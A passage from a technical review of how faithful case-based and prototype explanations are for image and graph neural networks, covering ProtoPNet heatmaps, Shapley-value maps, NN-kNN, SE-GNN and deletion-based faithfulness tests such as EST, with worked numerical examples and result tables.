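| Symmetry | Interchangeable pixels have equal shares | None reported |

ProtoPNet's last layer is a weighted sum, and weighted sums satisfy all six axioms. But ProtoPNet first uses a logarithm to convert each distance into a similarity, so its scores are weighted sums of the similarities, not the distances. Wolf and colleagues therefore remove the logarithm.

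Wolf and colleagues construct a tiny two-layer network to show that heatmaps can point to the wrong place. Its input is a three-by-three grid of pixels with only the top-left pixel on. The first layer moves every value one step down and to the right, so the active value ends up in the centre. The second layer moves it again and shrinks the grid to two by two, which puts the value in the bottom-right cell. ProtoPNet's method would stretch this grid over the image and highlight the bottom right, although the only pixel that mattered was at the top left.

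A single such network disproves the general assumption that a cell describes the pixels at the same position. It does not show how large the error is in trained networks, where a cell may still depend mostly on nearby pixels.

As a replacement, Wolf and colleagues propose ProtoPFaith, which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the distance to a prototype when that pixel is added to each possible combination of the others. ProtoPFaith replaces the missing pixels with a fixed baseline value.

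For example, suppose an image has two pixels. The distance to a prototype is 4 with neither pixel, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 0 with both. Adding the first pixel lowers the distance by 1 if the second is absent and by 2 if it is present, so its value is the average, −1.5. The second pixel's value is −2.5, and the two values sum to the full change of −4. Computing exact values for a photograph would require far too many combinations, so ProtoPFaith approximates them, which took about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

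Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on photographs of birds and dogs and on chest X-rays. For each prototype, they started with the training image it came from, which is at distance zero from the prototype. They then blanked out pixels in the order of importance given by the map and recorded how much the distance grew. A more negative score means that the map identified more influential pixels.

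| Dataset | Encoder | ProtoPNet heatmaps | ProtoPFaith maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | ConvNet | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith's scores were more than 1,000 times as large as ProtoPNet's for every encoder. The test favours Shapley values because both measure how the distance changes when pixels are missing. Even so, ProtoPNet's scores were so close to zero that the pixels it ranked highest had almost no effect on the distance. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, but the proof applies to any encoder that can move information across the image.

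ProtoPFaith's maps are harder to read because they often spread over most of the image instead of marking one part, such as a beak. Wolf and colleagues take this as evidence that the prototypes depend on most of the image. If so, ProtoPNet's neat boxes are less faithful than they look. On the X-rays, one network learned only three distinct prototypes of a possible 14 and still reached a balanced accuracy of 79.8%.

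### Rewriting a network as a sum over cases

Mathematical guarantees are also possible for post-hoc explanations. The linear model that Yan and colleagues fit to a network's embeddings has a score that equals a sum over training cases:

$$\hat Q(x,a)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,r_i(a),\qquad \alpha_i(x)=\phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1}\phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is the embedding of input x, r_i(a) is the outcome of action a in case i, and α_i(x) is the coefficient of case i. The matrix G is the sum of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ over all training cases.

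The coefficients do not measure closeness. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with the training cases at 1, 2 and −1 and the new input at 1. Then G = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and each coefficient is the case's embedding divided by 6. The outcomes in the table are invented.

| Training case | Distance from new input | Coefficient | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 3 | 0.5 |
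| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1/6 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | | **3.0** |

The case at 1 is identical to the new input but has half the coefficient of the case at 2, because the fitted model is a straight line through zero and cases far from zero have more influence on its slope. The case at −1 has a negative coefficient, so its bad outcome raises the score. The sum is correct, but ranking cases by coefficient would not produce a neighbour explanation.

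Yan and colleagues want to interpret the coefficients through case-based decision theory, in which people judge an action by its results in past cases, weighted by how relevant each case is. This interpretation fails if any coefficient is negative. All 250 inputs they checked in an electricity market bidding task had negative coefficients, and on average 44% of an input's coefficients were negative. Replacing these with zero would make the interpretation possible but change the scores. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on this change, but it was typically 54 times the winning action's lead, too large to guarantee the same decision. They did not measure the actual change.

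If S(x, a) is the network's score and â is the linear model's preferred action, the condition that guarantees agreement between the two models is

$$\hat Q(x,\hat a)-\max_{b\neq\hat a}\hat Q(x,b)\;>\;2\max_a\bigl|S(x,a)-\hat Q(x,a)\bigr|$$

The factor of 2 allows for the linear model overrating the winner and underrating the runner-up, each by the largest error. In one bidding decision, the linear model scored the three possible bids 14.06, 6.07 and −2.60, while the network scored them 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36. The winner's lead of 7.99 was more than twice the largest error of 1.29, so the condition held.

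Yan and colleagues tested the condition on bidding and on two tasks built from records of incomes and credit-card debts. The inputs were real, but the researchers constructed the outcomes of each action.

| Task | Same action, all inputs | Inputs that meet the condition | Same action when the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Income records | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
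| Credit-card debt | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The theorem adds little for any single input, because checking its condition requires both models' scores, and anyone who has those can already see whether the models choose the same action. It would be more useful if a limit on the error were known in advance.

Agreement on an action is also weak evidence that two models chose it for the same reasons. Yan and colleagues compared the bidding network with a separate rule that averaged the outcomes of the 50 most similar past cases. The two chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.112.

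A short list of cases can also misrepresent the sum. For the bidding decision above, Yan and colleagues list the three cases that most supported the chosen bid over the runner-up and the three that most opposed it. Together, the six contributed −0.70, which favours the runner-up. The remaining cases contributed 8.70, so thousands of small contributions decided the result.

Other tests cast doubt on lists of leading cases. In an artificial task, Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis during training. Halfway through, the linear model already reproduced the network's scores almost perfectly, but only about 25 of the 30 cases with the largest coefficients were the same as at the end. When they removed the ten most supportive cases and refitted the linear model, the winner's lead barely changed, and the effect was not clearly different from removing ten random cases. As with Su and colleagues'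 wrapper boxes, other cases could replace the ones removed.

### Building the sum into the model

A model that computes its prediction as a sum over cases does not need a theorem to show that the sum matches the prediction. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, describe such a model, NN-kNN. Its score for class y combines several steps:

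$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_{c}w_c\;\sigma^*\Bigl(b_c-\sum_j v_{cj}\,\delta_j(q,c)\Bigr)\;\mathbf 1(y_c=y)$$

For each training case c, the model measures the distance δ_j from the new input q on every feature j and weights it by v_cj. The function σ* turns the weighted distances into an activation between 0 and 1. The activation is near 1 for a case identical to the input and near 0 for a case farther away than its radius b_c. The model multiplies the activation by the case's weight w_c and adds the product to the score of the case's class. Training sets the radii and both kinds of weight, so the number of cases that contribute substantially to the scores can vary from one input to the next.

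The feature weights help explain why two cases count as similar. In an artificial dataset, one feature determined the class for some inputs and another feature for the rest. NN-kNN learned one set of weights that ignored the first feature and another that ignored the second. It was 93.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary network. On images and text, however, the weights apply to the numbers in an embedding, which have no obvious meaning.

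Ye and colleagues also compared NN-kNN with ordinary networks that used the same kind of encoder. On CIFAR-10, NN-kNN was 68.8% accurate and the ordinary network was 68.9% accurate. On house numbers, the figures were 86.7% and 87.5%. The encoders were small and far below the standard of 2025, so it is unclear whether NN-kNN would stay this close to ordinary networks with stronger encoders.

In these tests on CIFAR-10, NN-kNN compared each image with a sample of 500 of the 50,000 training images. An evenly drawn sample of that size has a 1% chance of including the nearest training image. The displayed cases are the most active in the sample, not in the whole training set, and another sample could produce different cases or even a different prediction.

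The sum is exact, but showing only the most active cases can still be misleading. Ye and colleagues show the two most active cases for each of three film reviews. The model rated "I loved looking at this movie" as positive, but the cases shown were labelled "very positive" and "negative", so the score for "positive" must have come entirely from other cases. The same was true of a review that the model rated as neutral. Ye and colleagues left a formal evaluation of the explanations to future work.

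### What the proofs leave open about the encoder

Most of these results start from existing embeddings, so they don't explain why the encoder placed two inputs close together. A list of neighbours doesn't explain this either.

The following construction, added in this report, takes the class collapse discussed for SE-GNN to its limit. For any classifier, we can build an encoder that maps each input to a code for the class the classifier predicts. If we store one correctly classified training example from each class, the nearest stored example always has the predicted label, so a one-neighbour model on these embeddings reproduces the classifier exactly. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1, whatever rule the classifier used. If the classifier recognised pneumonia by a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, the model would still present a real case of pneumonia as the nearest neighbour.

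Explaining this model by the features of its embeddings would only identify the numbers that encode the class. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* shows that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction can also be computationally hard, although existing solvers can find it in practice.

Shapley values for pixels do take the encoder into account, because they measure how changes to the image affect the final distance. In the X-ray example, they could show that the mark in the corner had reduced the distance between the two images. But like Kenny and colleagues' boxes, they would not show which property of those pixels mattered.

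## Experiments on graph models

An encoder that encodes only the class can score perfectly on consistency and sufficiency, so only experiments can show how much information beyond the class trained encoders preserve. Most experiments on graph models measure something easier, such as whether the prediction is correct, whether the retrieved nodes have the right class, or whether people find those nodes similar.

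### SE-GNN's accuracy

Dai and Wang tested SE-GNN on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They compared it with ordinary GNNs and with three models that add a vote to an already trained network. These models use the embeddings from the network's final layer to find the nearest labelled nodes, then take a weighted vote. GCN-K uses a GCN, which is a standard type of GNN, GIN-K uses another type of GNN, and MLP-K uses a network that ignores edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

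| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.8 | 71.9 | 78.4 |
| GIN | 80.5 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| SuperGAT | 82.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 79.1 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| MLP-K | 53.9 | 61.6 | 73.2 |
| GCN-K | 78.8 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| GIN-K | 78.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SE-GNN | 80.4 | 73.8 | 80.0 |

In results from 2021, SE-GNN had the highest accuracy on Citeseer and Pubmed. On Cora it was 2 points behind SuperGAT, a GNN that also learns to predict edges. Replacing the GCN's own classifier with a vote lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. SE-GNN trains its embeddings for the vote and avoided most or all of that loss. In Dai and Wang's later tests, their prototype model PxGNN was more accurate than SE-GNN on a citation network.

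Dai and Wang also corrupted up to 25% of Citeseer's edges. At the highest level of an attack designed to reduce accuracy, SE-GNN beat the GCN by more than 10%. Dai and Wang suggest that false edges have low similarity scores, so the model does not select them as matches. The formula supports this only for false edges around labelled nodes, which can go unmatched. The formula implies that a false edge around the new node still counts in the average.

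### Planted neighbours and edge matches

Real citation networks do not record which papers a model should treat as similar, so Dai and Wang built Syn-Cora, an artificial graph of 1,677 nodes. They took the neighbourhoods of 21 nodes from Cora, three for each class, made copies with altered features and edges, and attached the copies to another part of Cora. The correct matches for a node are its counterparts in other copies of the same neighbourhood, and the correct match for an edge is the corresponding edge in such a copy.

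| Model | Correct class | Correct edge matches |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-K | 93.8% | not applicable |
| GCN-K | 94.8% | 25.1% |
| GIN-K | 94.6% | 18.2% |
| SE-GNN | 97.7% | 81.1% |

GCN-K predicted the right class for nearly 95% of nodes but matched only a quarter of the edges correctly. It was also worse than SE-GNN at retrieving copies of the right pattern. Neither failure necessarily lowers accuracy, because a node from the wrong pattern can still have the right class. If all patterns had equal numbers of copies, a model that recognised only the class would retrieve the right pattern a third of the time and could still classify every node correctly.

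Dai and Wang blame over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated message passing to make embeddings alike. Suppose four nodes in a row have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and in each round every node takes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. After two rounds, the values are 0.17, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.83. Each edge's embedding is the average of its end nodes, so the three edges have moved from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gaps between the edges have halved, so noise can more easily make the wrong edge look like the best match.

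This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because GCN-K and SE-GNN also differ in their training. GCN-K is trained only to separate classes, which does not require it to distinguish between edges. SE-GNN's contrastive losses train it to recognise the same node or edge in altered copies of a graph, which is almost exactly the task in Syn-Cora. When Dai and Wang removed either of these losses, SE-GNN did much worse. Avoiding over-smoothing is also not enough by itself, since MLP-K passes no messages and therefore cannot over-smooth, yet it too retrieved less accurate neighbours than SE-GNN.

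The edge scores measure whether the matches are correct, not whether they are faithful to the model's computation. GCN-K finds its matches in a separate step that has no effect on its vote, so they would not explain its predictions even if they were all correct. SE-GNN uses its matches to calculate similarity, so the 19% that are wrong describe its computation as accurately as the rest.

Dai and Wang used a second artificial graph, BA-Shapes, to test SE-GNN's scores for important edges. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The model must classify each node as belonging to the top, middle or bottom of a house, or to none. The probability that an edge from the house scored higher than an edge from elsewhere was 98.1% for SE-GNN, compared with 95.6% for GNNExplainer and 98.7% for PGExplainer, two post-hoc methods.

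This test assumes that a model must use the house to classify the nodes correctly. But PIGNN relied on a three-node loop in a dataset whose makers had planted a five-node ring, which shows that a model can use a different clue.

### Same-class precision and human ratings

On the real citation networks, Dai and Wang measured precision at k, the share of the k most similar labelled nodes that have the new node's true class. SE-GNN beat the three voting models by a large margin at every k they tried, from 1 to 8.

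High precision is useful for prediction, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. An encoder that first determines a node's class and then places the node among labelled nodes of that class has perfect precision whenever the class is right. A faithful explanation can also have low precision when the prediction is wrong. If 20 of 25 voters lead a model to assign a paper to the wrong subject, an accurate display shows those 20 voters, which lowers precision. Precision at 8 also covers only eight voters, while SE-GNN used at least 25.

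Dai and Wang then asked 30 annotators to judge whether the retrieved nodes were similar to the new ones. Each annotator rated at least 15 cases as 0 or 1. The paper defines 0 as "similar" and 1 as "dissimilar" but treats higher averages as better, so the labels are presumably reversed.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-K | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| GCN-K | 0.405 | 0.311 | 0.348 |
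| GIN-K | 0.207 | 0.326 | 0.252 |
| SE-GNN | 0.763 | 0.733 | 0.674 |

The annotators saw drawings of the two neighbourhoods, with matched edges numbered and nodes positioned according to their features. They could judge whether the drawings looked alike, but not how the model had reached its prediction. The voters determine the prediction as fully in GCN-K as in SE-GNN, but the annotators rated GCN-K's voters far lower. The ratings show that SE-GNN's voters are more plausible.

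### Tests that delete parts of a graph

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the input and see whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies. Christiansen and colleagues did this in 2023 for ProtGNN and PIGNN, which compare graphs with learned prototypes, and for GISST, which has no prototypes and learns to concentrate on a small part of the graph. Each model marks a subgraph E of the input graph G as its explanation and leaves a remainder C. The first measure, unfaithfulness, compares the class probabilities for the whole graph with those for the explanation alone:

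$$\text{Unf}=1-e^{-\text{KL}(p(Y\mid G)\,\Vert\,p(Y\mid E))}$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the model gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the whole graph, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the explanation alone, KL is 0.23 and unfaithfulness is 0.20. The other two measures use only the predicted class:

$$\text{Fid}^-=\bigl|\mathbf 1(\hat y=y)-\mathbf 1(\hat y^{E}=y)\bigr|,\qquad \text{Fid}^+=\bigl|\mathbf 1(\hat y=y)-\mathbf 1(\hat y^{C}=y)\bigr|$$

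Here y is the true class, and ŷ, ŷ^E and ŷ^C are the predictions for the whole graph, the explanation and the remainder. A low Fid⁻ means the explanation is enough to preserve the result, and a high Fid⁺ means the result changes without it. Because all four datasets have two classes, it follows that each measure's average is the share of graphs whose prediction changes. In the example above, Fid⁻ is 0 because the prediction stays the same.

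Christiansen and colleagues compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. Two of their datasets contain molecules. Those in MUTAG are labelled by whether they cause mutations, and those in BBBP by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. The other two datasets, Ba2Motif and BaMS, are artificial. Each Ba2Motif graph contains either a house or a ring, and the label of a BaMS graph depends on whether exactly two of three shapes are present. PIGNN+P builds on ProtoPNet, and PIGNN+T on a related image model that keeps its prototypes more distinct. In each cell, the first number is for the explanation and the second is for the random subgraph.

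| Dataset | Model | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) | Fid⁺ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
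| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+P | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+T | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+T | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |

Christiansen and colleagues left ProtGNN out of the artificial datasets because its accuracy there was only 51% and 64%.

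Keeping only the explanation preserved the prediction more often than keeping a random subgraph in eight of the ten comparisons. Deleting the explanation changed the prediction more often than deleting a random subgraph in only five, and in three of those the difference was 0.03 or less. The worst case is PIGNN+P on Ba2Motif, where the model classified every graph correctly. Deleting its explanations changed 1% of predictions, while deleting random subgraphs changed half of them, so the graphs apparently still contained what the model relied on after the explanations were deleted.

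On MUTAG, random subgraphs matched ProtGNN's perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, so that score does not show that ProtGNN's explanations are better than random ones.

The MUTAG figures are imprecise. Each test set contained about 19 molecules, and PIGNN+P's Fid⁻ of 0.26 had a standard deviation of 0.26 over five runs. Deleting part of a graph also produces inputs unlike the training data, such as half a molecule, and this alone may change a prediction. Comparing the results with those for random subgraphs of the same size partly controls for this.

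Christiansen and colleagues suspect that these failures arise when the model translates prototypes back into nodes and edges. Very different subgraphs can have similar embeddings, so a similarity score cannot be traced to one set of nodes. They did not test this hypothesis, and it cannot explain every failure, because GISST has no prototypes and its explanations on BBBP still did worse than random subgraphs on all three measures.

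The study did not include SE-GNN. SE-GNN's voters are real labelled nodes, so listing them needs no such mapping, and the problem would probably affect only its drawings of matched edges.

### Subgraphs that encode the answer

Much recent work on self-explainable GNNs concerns models with two parts. A selector e picks a subgraph of the input graph G, and a classifier g predicts from that subgraph alone, so the prediction is g(e(G)). Training rewards correct predictions and penalises large subgraphs.

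Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, under ideal conditions, several such models learn to select the smallest subgraph that preserves the label. This works well when the label depends on the presence of a particular shape, but can be uninformative in other cases. For example, suppose one classifier accepts graphs with at least one edge, and another accepts graphs in which every node has an edge. For any graph that both accept, a single edge is a smallest explanation, so the explanations do not distinguish the two rules.

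A single-edge explanation can also receive the lowest possible faithfulness score. If the graph has other edges, deleting the selected one does not change the first classifier's answer, so the explanation is not necessary for that answer.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, identify a worse problem, which is that the selected subgraph can have nothing to do with the label. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick the violet node if the graph is positive and the green node if it is negative. The classifier only has to learn which label each colour stands for. The model then predicts every label correctly, but explains each prediction with a node that appears in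 every graph, whether or not the label is positive.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that a fixed rule determines the labels, that every graph contains one "anchor" node for each class, and that the selector gives every node either the highest or the lowest score. Five published types of model (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can then reach the lowest possible expected loss by using the anchor nodes as a code for the classes.

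The proof for SMGNN shows why. SMGNN's loss consists of the prediction error, a penalty proportional to the total score of the selected nodes, and a term that is zero when every score is 0 or 1. An anchor node encodes the label, so the prediction error is zero, and no explanation can be smaller than one node. In a graph with 20 red and blue nodes, selecting all the nodes that the label depends on would incur 20 times the penalty of selecting only the violet node.

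Such a model has perfect consistency, as Dasgupta and colleagues define it, because the same colour always accompanies the same prediction. The problem appears in sufficiency. Every graph contains a green node, so the explanation "green" applies to all of them, and its score is only the share of graphs that the model classifies as negative. Both of these points are derivations. A model that swapped the two colours would be equally good.

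### The extension sufficiency test

Common measures can miss these explanations because each makes only one kind of change. Suppose a graph has seven red nodes, four blue nodes and one green node, and the green node is the explanation. Deleting edges doesn't change the colours, so the prediction stays negative. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the prediction is still negative because the example's rule treats a tie as negative.

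Azzolin and colleagues' extension sufficiency test (EST) also considers everything in between. It keeps the explanation R, adds back different parts of the original graph G, and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\bigr)$$

Here d measures the distance between predictions. If the test adds back the violet node and the four blue ones but no red ones, the prediction becomes positive and the test rejects the explanation.

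Azzolin and colleagues applied EST to models trained with their usual losses, but with settings that encouraged short explanations. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. SST2P contains sentences with positive or negative sentiment, each with an isolated comma and full stop. The table compares the shares of explanations that EST and a version of Fid⁻ rejected. It covers the cases in which the paper describes typical explanations.

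| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Typical explanation | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green, violet | DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| Red, blue, green, violet | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% | 54.1% |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background patches | 99.5% | 68.9% |
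| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | Single, weakly informative atoms | 64.5% | 50.7% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | Single, weakly informative atoms | 75.2% | 61.9% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole sentence | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce explanations unrelated to the task, but does not always. SMGNN highlighted background patches in images but sensible words in sentences. The results also depend on the settings. Azzolin and colleagues limited DIR's explanations to 1% of each colour graph and 10% of each sentence, instead of the 50% and 60% they had otherwise used.

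The experiments also show that a model can be deliberately trained to give misleading explanations with little or no loss of accuracy. Such models were used to test the measures on explanations known to be unfaithful. Wherever an existing measure rejected almost none of these explanations, EST rejected about half or more.

EST measures only sufficiency, so it misses irrelevant material in an explanation that also contains everything relevant. GSAT's explanations on SST2P passed every time because they left nothing out. EST may also reject a faithful explanation when a partial graph is so unusual that the model misclassifies it. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms so that fewer users are deceived. Testing every partial graph is rarely practical, because even a 13-node graph with a one-node explanation has 4,096 possible combinations of the other nodes. The experiments tried 50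 partial graphs per explanation.

These models select subgraphs and do not retrieve labelled nodes, so the theorem does not cover SE-GNN. It still suggests that a training loss that rewards correct answers does not by itself reward explanations that reveal how the model reached those answers. If class collapse occurred in SE-GNN, for example, the retrieved nodes would indicate only the class, much as the violet node does. Nobody appears to have run a test like EST on a model that retrieves neighbours.

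### Redundant and unstable explanations

A weak penalty on the size of explanations causes a different problem. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied why the same type of model gives different explanations when training starts from different random numbers. They trace this to redundancy. When the penalty is weak, the model can include irrelevant edges, and these edges vary from run to run. Combining the explanations of several models reduces the problem, but training five models instead of one takes about 400% more computation.

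Explanations can also change without retraining. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, link faithfulness to self-consistency, meaning that a model run on its own explanation should select that explanation again. Existing models often fail this test, mostly on edges that the datasets mark as unimportant. Tai and colleagues therefore train the model further, penalizing differences between the first and second explanations.

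However, a self-consistent explanation is not necessarily faithful. If the colour-coding model runs on the green node alone, it finds a tie between red and blue and selects the green node again (a derivation), so the explanation is self-consistent even though the green node is irrelevant.

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, explain the instability by message passing. Giving some edges less weight changes the embeddings of the nodes around them, and these embeddings determine the edge scores in the second run. They hypothesise that the model has learned a firm signal for some edges, whose scores stay stable, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings. Their remedy reduces an edge's first score m⁽¹⁾ according to how much it changes in the second run:

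$$\tilde m=\max\bigl(0,\,(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\bigr)$$

The constant η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 ends up at 0.4, while an edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and moves ahead of it.

Across four models and four datasets, the correction made explanations more plausible in all 16 cases, raising their agreement with the known important edges by up to 3.9 percentage points. It required only 4–6% more computation. Results for Fid⁻, a measure of faithfulness for which lower is better, were mixed. For one model on a dataset of mutation-causing molecules, it rose from 0.37% to 1.22%.

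A weak penalty on size leads to redundant explanations, but a stronger one can cause other problems. When Tai and colleagues raised SMGNN's penalty to its highest level, accuracy on Ba2Motif fell from at least 95% to 81%, and even the scores of important edges began to depend on their surroundings. A very strong penalty can also lead to the coded explanations that Azzolin and colleagues found.

SE-GNN has no such penalty, but one could run a similar check by training it several times and comparing the nodes it retrieves. Dai and Wang averaged their results over five runs but do not report whether the runs retrieved the same neighbours.

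### Exemplars and graphs with mixed connections

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses similar cases to describe a whole class instead of a single prediction. The method is applied post-hoc to a trained GNN. It looks for exemplars, which are training nodes that are among the k nearest neighbours of many other nodes with the same predicted class. An exemplar covers the nodes that have it as one of these neighbours. The method repeatedly adds the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

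For each exemplar, a language model then writes a rule, in the form of a short program, that should hold for the nodes the exemplar represents and fail for others. The model revises the rule after seeing the mistakes and translates it into plain language. One rule for papers on neural networks mentions words such as "backpropagation" and connections to other such papers.

Fidelity here is the share of test nodes for which the rules give the same prediction as the GNN. Armgaan and colleagues tested four homophilous graphs, in which connected nodes usually have the same label, and four that they class as heterophilous, in which connected nodes often have different labels.

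| Graph | Type | GnnXemplar | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | homophilous | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | homophilous | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | homophilous | 0.78 | no usable result |
| ogbn-arxiv | homophilous | 0.84 | no usable result |
| Amazon-ratings | heterophilous | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Questions | heterophilous | 0.92 | no usable result |
| Minesweeper | heterophilous | 0.86 | 0.54 |
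| BA-Shapes | heterophilous | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The other methods were designed to classify small graphs such as molecules, so the comparison favours GnnXemplar. High agreement also does not show that the GNN follows the rules. The language model receives the GNN's predictions for the surrounding nodes, so a rule can assign a paper to a class if the GNN assigns most of its neighbours to that class. Such a rule may predict the GNN's answers well without explaining how the GNN classified the neighbours.

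The rules can still reveal a model's mistakes. In Questions, a network of active and inactive users, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described the opposite pattern. Armgaan and colleagues examined the GNN's predictions and found that it labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The rule accurately described the incorrect pattern that the GNN had learned.

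Armgaan and colleagues showed 60 people the same explanations as text and as drawings of subgraphs. Participants answered five questions each and preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The margin was smallest, 36 to 24, for a question with a deliberately simple drawing. The study measured only preference, so it does not show whether the text helped people understand the model.

No published study appears to have tested retrieved labelled neighbours as explanations on heterophilous graphs. GnnXemplar was tested on such graphs, but its results are weak evidence about models that predict from retrieved neighbours. SE-GNN's main tests used citation networks, where papers tend to cite others on the same subject. BA-Shapes is a partial exception, since four of the six edges in each house connect nodes with different labels, but Dai and Wang report only how well SE-GNN ranked important edges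 on that graph.

This test matters because SE-GNN mixes the features of connected nodes into each embedding. In a payment network where fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers, a fraudster's embedding would contain much information about honest customers. The model might then retrieve honest customers as similar examples, or it might recognise the unusual mixture and retrieve other fraudsters. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a generator of artificial graphs with an adjustable homophily coefficient. The generator could supply part of the test, but the coefficient changes the nodes' features, not which labels are connected.

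## Experiments on image and text models

Most tests of graph explanations delete nodes or edges. Researchers working with images and text have also altered pixels, removed prototypes from the calculation and replaced the trained network with an untrained one. Much of this work predates 2025 and used small or old networks, so its exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Changing the image

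ProtoPNet's pairs of matching patches help a reader only if patches with similar embeddings also look similar to a person, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both conditions on photographs of 200 bird species in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*.

They began with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match somewhere absurd, such as the bird's stomach. If S contains the grid cells where the prototype originally matched, S′ contains the target cells and g is the similarity at each cell, the search looks for noise δ that maximises

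$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S'}g_{ij}(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}g_{ij}(x+\delta)$$

The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, too little for people to see. The network still classified the noisy photographs correctly, but its best match for a bird's head could now be a stomach.

To measure how often this worked, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 photographs and tried to move each of the five most similar prototypes. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They also tried adversarial training, which adds noise to the training images that is designed to cause mistakes.

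| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the matches much more stable but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The success rates are generous because noise counted as successful if it moved one match out of five to any other patch, absurd or not. The moved matches are still faithful in the strict sense, since the stomach's embedding was close to the prototype and that similarity entered the score. But with the noise, readers can't infer a visible likeness from a close match.

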